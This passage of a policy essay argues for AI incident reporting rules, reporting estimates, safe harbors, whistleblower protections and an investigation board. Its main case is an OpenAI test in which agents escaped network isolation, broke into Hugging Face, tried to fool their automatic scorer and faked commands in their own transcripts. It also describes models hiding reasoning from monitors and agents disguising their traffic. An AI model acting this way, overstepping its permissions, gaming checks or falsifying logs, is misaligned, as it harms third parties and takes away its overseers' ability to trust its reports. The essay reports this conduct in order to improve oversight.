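Some of this information is too sensitive to send to an agency routinely. Ezell and colleagues propose that the report include the model version, tool descriptions and redacted logs, and that the developer keep the full logs and a history of changes to the model for investigators who ask. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident to make a company reveal its secrets in the required report.

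GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. It should also specify how long they must keep it. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, which requires some logs to be kept for at least six months. That minimum might have been too short for the January break-in that Anthropic found in August.

GovAI also wants more reliable attribution, or ways to establish whose agent did something. A developer could make its agents identify themselves to the websites they visit, but an escaped agent may drop the label or send its traffic through someone else's service. In July, some agents reached the internet through a computing environment belonging to another company's customer, and others had an outside screenshot service load pages for them. Hugging Face would have seen those services' addresses, which would not have led to OpenAI. An agency could trace an agent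 to its developer more reliably by comparing the victim's records with the times, account names and commands in developers' reports.

### A sample report on the Hugging Face breach

The table fills in the proposed fields from public accounts. Most of the facts come from OpenAI's technical report and the outside review that OpenAI requested, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

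| Field | Public information | Unknown or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11–13 | — |
| Model version | An unreleased research model, which drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol | Exact version of each model |
| Stage of use | Internal cybersecurity testing | — |
| Instructions | Exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a code that proves success; some tasks were impossible by mistake | Full wording given to each agent |
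| Tools and permissions | A computer environment isolated from the internet, with a shared login to Artifactory | Exact tools available to each agent |
| Number of agents | Tens of thousands launched; about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | Total hours they ran |
| Safeguards | Running: network isolation and some security monitoring. Not running: the public product's cyber safeguards, instructions and automatic review, and monitors that read models' reasoning | Whether those safeguards would have stopped the attack |
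| Effect | Commands run on 41 servers; production credentials and some internal data obtained; four private code repositories downloaded | Full effect on other companies |
| Earlier warnings | Around May 26, June 27 and July 5 | Who in management knew of each |
| Detection | OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack | How much longer detection would have taken without that announcement |
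| Notice | Hugging Face on July 20, by the technical report; the public on July 21 | OpenAI's other account puts both on July 21 |
| Gaps in the logs | Agents had faked some commands in about 7% of the transcripts that the reviewers evaluated, always on a small scale | How much agents altered in the other transcripts |
| Likely cause | Agents with impossible tasks tried to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face for clues about how it worked | Why so many agents joined in and none raised an alarm that stopped the attack |

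OpenAI could not have filled in all of this within 72 hours. The number of agents and the altered transcripts became public only on August 26. The explanation also changed. In the first accounts, agents were looking for the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. This affects the remedy, because moving the answers somewhere safer would do little about agents trying to deceive the scorer.

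Axios reports that the agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into an account at another service that OpenAI did not name. A completed report should identify every affected company to the agency, even if the public version does not.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

An agency can estimate how many incidents it is missing if two independent sources have looked for them. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. If *n*₁ is the number of incidents in one source, *n*₂ the number in the other and *m* the number in both, the estimated total is:

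*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a developer's search finds 40 control incidents in a quarter. An outside auditor separately searches the same records and finds 30, including 12 of the developer's 40, or 30%. If the auditor also found 30% of all incidents, the total is 30 / 0.3 = 100. The two lists contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so both searches missed about 42.

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

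1. Both sources cover the same systems and period, and define an incident in the same way.
2. Finding an incident in one source does not make it more or less likely to appear in the other.
3. Within at least one source, every incident has about the same chance of discovery.
4. Analysts can tell when two records describe the same incident.

AI records will often violate the second and third assumptions. If both searches use similar software, both will find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones. In the invented example, this might raise the overlap from 12 to 20, which would lower the estimated total to 60 and make it seem that only 10 incidents were missing. An auditor who searched Claude's transcripts with Claude, as Anthropic did, would probably find too many of the same incidents as Anthropic.

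When two sources cover different kinds of incidents, an estimate based on the overlap between their lists will overstate how many incidents are missing. Victims mostly see break-ins from outside, while a developer also sees agents misbehaving on its own network, so their lists would have little overlap even if both were nearly complete. Neither list would include an incident that left no usable record anywhere. An agency should therefore publish a range and explain how the sources might depend on each other.

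### Turning counts into rates

Incident counts need a measure of use, just as crash counts need mileage. One such measure is the agent-hour, which is one agent running for one hour, so 100 agents running for 30 minutes make 50 agent-hours. The numbers below are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Control incidents found | 24 | 6 |
| Agent-hours run | 12 million | 4 million |
| Share of agent-hours searched | 100% | 25% |
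| Incidents per million agent-hours run | 2 | 1.5 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours searched | 2 | 6 |

Company B found fewer incidents than Company A, and slightly fewer per hour that its agents ran. But it searched only 1 million of those hours for incidents. If those hours were typical of the rest, its agents cause incidents three times as often as Company A's.

A small search that finds no incidents is only weak evidence that incidents are rare. As a rough rule, if a company finds no incidents in *h* agent-hours, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*h*, at 95% confidence. If it finds none in 200,000 agent-hours, for example, there could still be up to 15 incidents per million agent-hours. This assumes that incidents occur independently and that the search would have found every incident.

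When agents cooperate, their actions can't be treated as independent incidents. The July breach could count as one incident or about 700, depending on whether the agency counts events or participating agents. Reports should give both numbers. Companies should also publish separate rates for different kinds of work, because an agent in a hard hacking test with its safeguards off has more opportunity to break into something than an agent filling in a spreadsheet. Rates are also harder to compare over time as models get faster, because faster models can take more actions in an hour.

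### Too many reports, and penalties for looking

The two-tier rule keeps most minor events out of the urgent channel, but the summaries could still become unmanageable if they included every automated alert. The first pass of Anthropic's largest search flagged 9.2 million transcripts. The duty to report should therefore begin after a reasonable review of an alert. The law would need a time limit for that review, or a company could leave awkward alerts unreviewed.

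Standard categories would make summaries easier to compare. Pustozerova and colleagues prefer categories to written accounts, partly because free text can reveal confidential information. But categories cover only failures someone has already thought of. An agency that listed the usual kinds of escape in April 2026 would probably have left out messages hidden in folder names. Each new kind of failure therefore needs a short description.

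Companies that monitor their agents closely have a more serious complaint, because they find more incidents and critics can use the high count against them. For example, California's attorney general mentioned 80 known incidents when he sued OpenAI, but that count means little without knowing how many agent-hours OpenAI ran and searched.

Reporting incidents per agent-hour searched reduces the disadvantage to developers that search thoroughly but does not remove it, since a thorough search also finds subtler incidents in each hour. A law could require every developer to make the same minimum search and penalize those that do not. Matias and Zhang also recommend making reports easier to file, because New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. That would help smaller companies most, but it would not persuade a large developer that fears a lawsuit to report.

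### Models that learn to hide

Pressure to report fewer incidents could tempt developers to retrain models in the way the federal guidance warns about, which only teaches a model to avoid its monitors. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized models for reasoning openly about cheating. Strong penalties of this kind could lead models to hide undesirable behavior. A developer's reported incident rate could then fall even though its models behaved as badly as before.

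In the July breach, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. In the cases the reviewers saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people. This suggests that agents hide what they think affects their score, so a developer that scores models on their visible reasoning may soon be unable to trust that reasoning.

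That is a good reason for developers to be careful about how they respond to incidents, but it does not justify leaving them unreported. A report could state whether the developer has since trained the model on the incident or against the monitor that detected it. Developers could also keep at least one monitor out of training and compare transcripts with network records that the agents cannot access. Matias and Zhang caution that scientists do not yet have a reliable way to keep models from misleading investigators, so none of these checks would be certain to work.

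### Open models and the companies that deploy agents

Reporting laws that apply only above a computing threshold would miss many agents. Matias and Zhang report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half the downloaded agents were built to operate in unconstrained environments. Many of the agents were for finance and business. A company can build such an agent on a small open model without training anything, so laws aimed at model developers would not cover it.

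A law could extend the reporting duty to companies that deploy agents with powerful permissions, such as control of payments or access to other people's computers. The deploying company knows what it asked the agent to do and which accounts the agent could use. If it rents the model from a developer, the developer may have records of the model's reasoning and know of similar failures elsewhere. In that case, both companies should report what they know under a shared incident number.

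Wei and Heim describe a similar arrangement for pesticides, in which farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centers and state governments all contribute information. The pesticide network is large because pesticides harm people in many places and no single company sees every case. It is also complicated. Small businesses could not reasonably be expected to search their records as thoroughly as OpenAI. A threshold based on an agent's permissions would exempt a shop whose agent only answers questions about opening hours.

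Someone who downloads an open model to attack others will not file a report. The first evidence will probably come from a victim or from the company whose servers the AI agent is using, as it did at Hugging Face. An agency that wants to hear about these cases has to accept reports from people who do not know which model was involved.

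## Protection for those who report, and independent investigation

The most useful part of an accident report often embarrasses the company. Other developers could learn from the June 27 advice to let OpenAI's test continue, but a plaintiff could use it as evidence of negligence. A company that expects both to read its report has good reason to keep it vague.

This has already happened in cybersecurity. After a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who handle such breaches and found that lawyers who fear such orders often tell investigators to leave out recommendations or to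 write no report at all.

AI companies may be doing something similar. A note from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes companies collecting bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the words "harm" or "incident". The note predicts that product liability will make companies more reluctant to collect incidents openly.

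### Four kinds of protection

People use "safe harbor" for several different arrangements, and injured people lose much more under some than others.

| Protection | What it does | Example | Cost to injured people | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The agency keeps the report from the public | SB 53's exemption from California's public records law | They may never learn who harmed them | Outsiders can't compare companies or check the agency |
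| Exclusion from evidence | Courts can't use the report against the company that filed it | Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | They must prove the same facts from other records | Little, if the agency publishes the report |
| Reduced penalties | The regulator lowers or waives its fine | The waiver for pilots who report to NASA | None, if they can still claim compensation | Lost fines, and less deterrence |
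| Immunity | Nobody can sue the company over the event | Senator Lummis's bill of 2025, for some AI errors | They bear their own losses | The company has less reason to prevent accidents |

Suppose an AI agent deletes a clinic's records, the clinic spends $2 million replacing them, and the agent's developer reports the accident. If the report is confidential, the clinic may not know whose agent was responsible unless the law also makes the developer tell victims. If courts exclude the report as evidence, the clinic's lawyers can still demand the agent's transcripts, but only if they know the transcripts exist. Waiving the developer's fine doesn't affect the clinic, because the developer still owes it $2 million, but immunity from lawsuits would leave the clinic to cover the loss itself.

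Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for audits and disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed such an exchange in June 2025. Developers would be protected from claims over their software's mistakes if they published how their models work, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used the software would stay liable for their own errors, and developers who acted recklessly would get no protection. But the required disclosure covers the model's specifications, so a company could gain the protection without reporting any accidents.

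Others want developers to pay for harm more often. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, supports a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect in the AI model. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, where the person who sets the charge generally pays for the damage even if they were careful.

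Under strict liability, a plaintiff would no longer need to prove that the company was careless, so admitting carelessness in a candid report would add less to the company's legal risk. But the company would also have fewer defenses left, so it would take on more risk by admitting that the accident happened at all.

### What the White House task force proposed in November

On November 12, 2026, Trump's Super Intelligence Force met to discuss how to get more companies to report. Press accounts differ on which companies it wanted to protect. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an article in Egypt's Shorouk News relaying Bloomberg, cites an unnamed official who said the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer. The article describes the aim as getting AI companies to report serious incidents.

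The administration's own statement points to a different group. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes its argument that the risks have changed for organizations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". Geller reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defenses an AI attack had overwhelmed. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, also links the legal protection to operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. It treats reporting by AI developers as a separate project, on which Emil Michael of the Pentagon described progress.

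The statement is better evidence than an anonymous summary. It mainly offers relief to victims of attacks, so Hugging Face might have benefited from it in July. OpenAI would have had little to gain, except perhaps regarding the research cluster its own agents took over. The relief is only a request to federal agencies, so it can't stop a victim from suing or end California's case against OpenAI.

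Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the statement did not specify which sectors would have to report or whether reporting would be voluntary. It was also unclear whether the relief would replace or extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that monitor their networks and exchange information about threats. That law was due to expire in December 2026.

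Bloomberg presented the November advice as a turn away from threats. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the task force's October warning to developers had demanded repairs as well as prompt reports. The two positions are compatible if the relief is for the companies attacked and the threats are for developers. But the threats may be weak, because legal experts cited in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* warn that product liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. According to Infobae, The Next Web doubted that the industry would volunteer bad news, since so many of the year's disclosures came months late or from third parties.

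GovAI's proposal is aimed at developers. It recommends pilot safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports, alongside independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from IAPS, another AI policy think tank, proposes legal protection for participating companies, penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and approved auditors to help detect it.

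A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how AI companies would respond. It could waive only the regulator's own fines, leave victims' claims intact, and end after two years unless lawmakers renewed it. Earlier reports would be a good sign, as would auditors finding fewer unreported incidents when they searched the same records as the companies. The number of reports would be a poor measure, since companies might file trivial ones to be safe.

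### When concealment pays

A developer that has found an accident can report it or keep quiet. Looking only at money, keeping quiet is cheaper if:

*q* × *C* < *D*

Here *q* is the chance that someone else reveals the accident, *C* is the company's loss if that happens, and *D* is its loss if it reports the accident itself.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the fines for concealment. A company that reports a break-in pays $8 million for repairs and compensation and $12 million in government penalties for the break-in itself, for a total of $20 million. If the company hides the break-in and someone reveals it, the company also pays a fine for the concealment. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would bring the total to $21 million, and the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would bring it to $50 million after 30 days.

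Suppose the victim has a 10% chance of exposing the break-in, an employee 20% and an auditor 30%, all independently. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or about 50%.

| Who might reveal it | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of hiding, $1 million fine | Expected cost of hiding, 30 days of daily fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 10% | $2.1 million | $5 million |
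| Victim and employee | 28% | $5.9 million | $14 million |
| Victim and auditor | 37% | $7.8 million | $18.5 million |
| All three | 50% | $10.4 million | $24.8 million |

Reporting the break-in costs the company $20 million, so hiding it saves money in seven of the eight cases. Reporting is cheaper only when the company faces daily fines and could be found out in all three ways. With a $1 million fine, reporting would be cheaper only if exposure were more than 95% likely.

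A safe harbor that waived the $12 million in penalties would reduce the cost of reporting to $8 million, making reporting cheaper than not reporting in four of the eight cases. Victims would still get their compensation. But the penalties also give the company a reason to prevent the break-in, so the safe harbor is worth having only if it brings in enough reports the agency would not otherwise have received.

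An auditor makes exposure more likely only if the findings can leave the company. Signatories of the White House accord promised to hire auditors by the end of December, but those auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that officials should also be able to verify what such auditors find. He says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government won't "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work".

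Victims may be even less reliable than the example assumes, because most victims in the 2026 cases noticed nothing. And the inequality applies only to accidents the company has found.

### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about an accident months before anyone outside the company, but speaking up can cost them money. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. CEO Sam Altman apologized, and the company dropped the terms.

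SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing certain employees by contract or punishing them for disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
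| What they can disclose | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; a violation of federal law; a lapse that could let foreigners steal the technology |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or their managers |
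| What they can win | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Their job back, double back pay, and damages |

Under SB 53, the first row excludes many of the people likely to see an accident. An engineer who trains agents and notices one on the internet may have no formal responsibility for safety. Irregular's staff don't work for a frontier developer, so SB 53 would not protect them, but the federal bill could cover them as contractors. The second row is also narrow, because SB 53 counts only risks of mass casualties or enormous damage as catastrophic. An OpenAI employee who told the attorney general about the agents' escape in May would have needed reasonable cause to believe that it showed a danger on that scale, or that the company had broken the law. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an employee who goes to a journalist or warns Hugging Face directly.

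SB 53 has one useful provision that the federal bill lacks. Large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, give anyone who reports a monthly update on the company's response, and normally pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. A board that receives such a report can't easily claim ignorance if stockholders later sue over its oversight.

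The FRONTIER Act could indirectly weaken California's whistleblower protection because it would override the state's reporting duties, and an employee can't expose the violation of a duty that no longer applies. Vague federal terms would also leave employees to guess, before they spoke, whether they were protected. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes another proposed framework for tying its whistleblower provisions to "severe risk" without defining the term.

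Even with generous legal protection, no employee could have reported the January 2026 break-in, because nobody at Anthropic had read the transcripts of it.

### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI asked two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the July breach. Their researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, published a review on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They used the agents' transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, to trace the attack to the agents' interest in how the scorer worked and to find the faked log entries.

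The reviewers were assigned to cover only July 7 to 13. That period began on the day OpenAI resumed the tests, so it excluded the first escape in May, the June 27 advice to let testing continue and most of the response to the crash on July 4. It ended six days before OpenAI noticed its agents, so it also excluded the slow detection. The reviewers could explain what the agents did, but almost all the management decisions that gave the agents the opportunity fell outside those dates.

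OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders read embarrassing transcripts when no law required it, but it chose its own investigators and the dates. METR also relies on developers for access to their models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, although its findings here were unflattering. GovAI says these voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

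### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest American precedent for a public investigator of AI accidents is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021. The Department of Homeland Security ran the board, and federal officials and private experts served on it part-time to examine major cyberattacks.

Its best-known report, published in April 2024, concerned a 2023 breach at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft key for confirming people's logins and used it to read email at 22 organizations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. As at Hugging Face, a victim noticed the breach first, in this case the State Department.

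In September 2023, Microsoft said publicly that the key had most likely leaked when a computer crashed and saved a copy of its memory. By November it had told the board that it had no evidence of this, but it did not correct the public account until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board concluded that the attack was preventable, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and made 25 recommendations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

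The board had no power to demand evidence, but it achieved this because Microsoft cooperated. It was also easy to abolish. On January 20, 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The board's members were then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies, and never finished.

### Designing an investigation board for AI

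CSET proposes an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI argues that companies' voluntary reports have proven insufficient. He calls for mandatory reporting, along with the ability to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use their AI internally.

A board would need subpoena power, because a developer with more to hide than Microsoft could decline to help. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, so courts would have to enforce the board's subpoenas quickly. The power should cover contractors and cloud companies as well as developers, and let the board order a company to preserve its logs on the first day. The board should also choose its own dates and questions, so that an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for example, could have started in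 May.

The board should be separate from the regulator, because the regulator may have contributed to the accident, as the FAA did in the TWA crash of 1974. Ortega instead proposes that the government agency coordinating the emergency response also investigate the cause, with access to the developer's models and documents. A single agency could act faster, but it would be investigating itself if it had ignored an earlier report. Congress could create the board by statute and give members fixed terms, so that a department couldn't end it with a memo. Members could still be removed early, as happened when Trump removed a member of the NTSB in May 2025, before his term was up.

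Expertise is the hardest requirement to meet. Most people who can interpret thousands of agent transcripts work for developers or for groups that depend on developers for access, and government salaries are far lower. The board could follow the NTSB, which lets companies supply engineers for fact-finding but has its own staff write the analysis. The board would also need enough computing power to rerun an accident and, preferably, a model from another company to help search the transcripts. Members who work for a competitor of the company under investigation would have to stay out of the case, as Cyber Safety Review Board members did when they had a conflict of interest.

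The evidence investigators collect could be dangerous. Transcripts of a successful break-in may describe flaws that other companies haven't fixed, and access to an unreleased model would be valuable to a thief. Investigators could go to the developer's premises to examine the most sensitive material, and keep a sealed technical report separate from the public one. The law should set a date for the public report, because a company can nearly always argue that publication is still unsafe.

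### Making sure the fix works

An investigation prevents little if the company doesn't act on the findings. GovAI would require developers to plan how they will fix failures, and would have someone check that they make the changes and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. Nobody from the Cyber Safety Review Board is left to check Microsoft's progress, for example, so the public largely depends on the company's own account.

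After an AI accident, the board could test a company's repairs as well as read its plan for them. After the Hugging Face breach, it could have given OpenAI 30 days to propose repairs, then had outside testers run the same models on the same impossible tasks, with the old routes to the internet closed. The testers would have looked for new routes as well as the old ones, because OpenAI's agents had found several. If the agents still tried to escape but the new barriers held, the board could have closed its recommendation on the barriers and left open the one on the model's behavior. It would have repeated the tests when OpenAI replaced the model, since a repair that worked for one model may fail for a more capable one.

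The board would also need to tell other developers and their contractors what it had learned, and ask each to confirm that it had checked for the same fault. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement already gives the industry a voluntary channel, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how it is implemented and used unclear.
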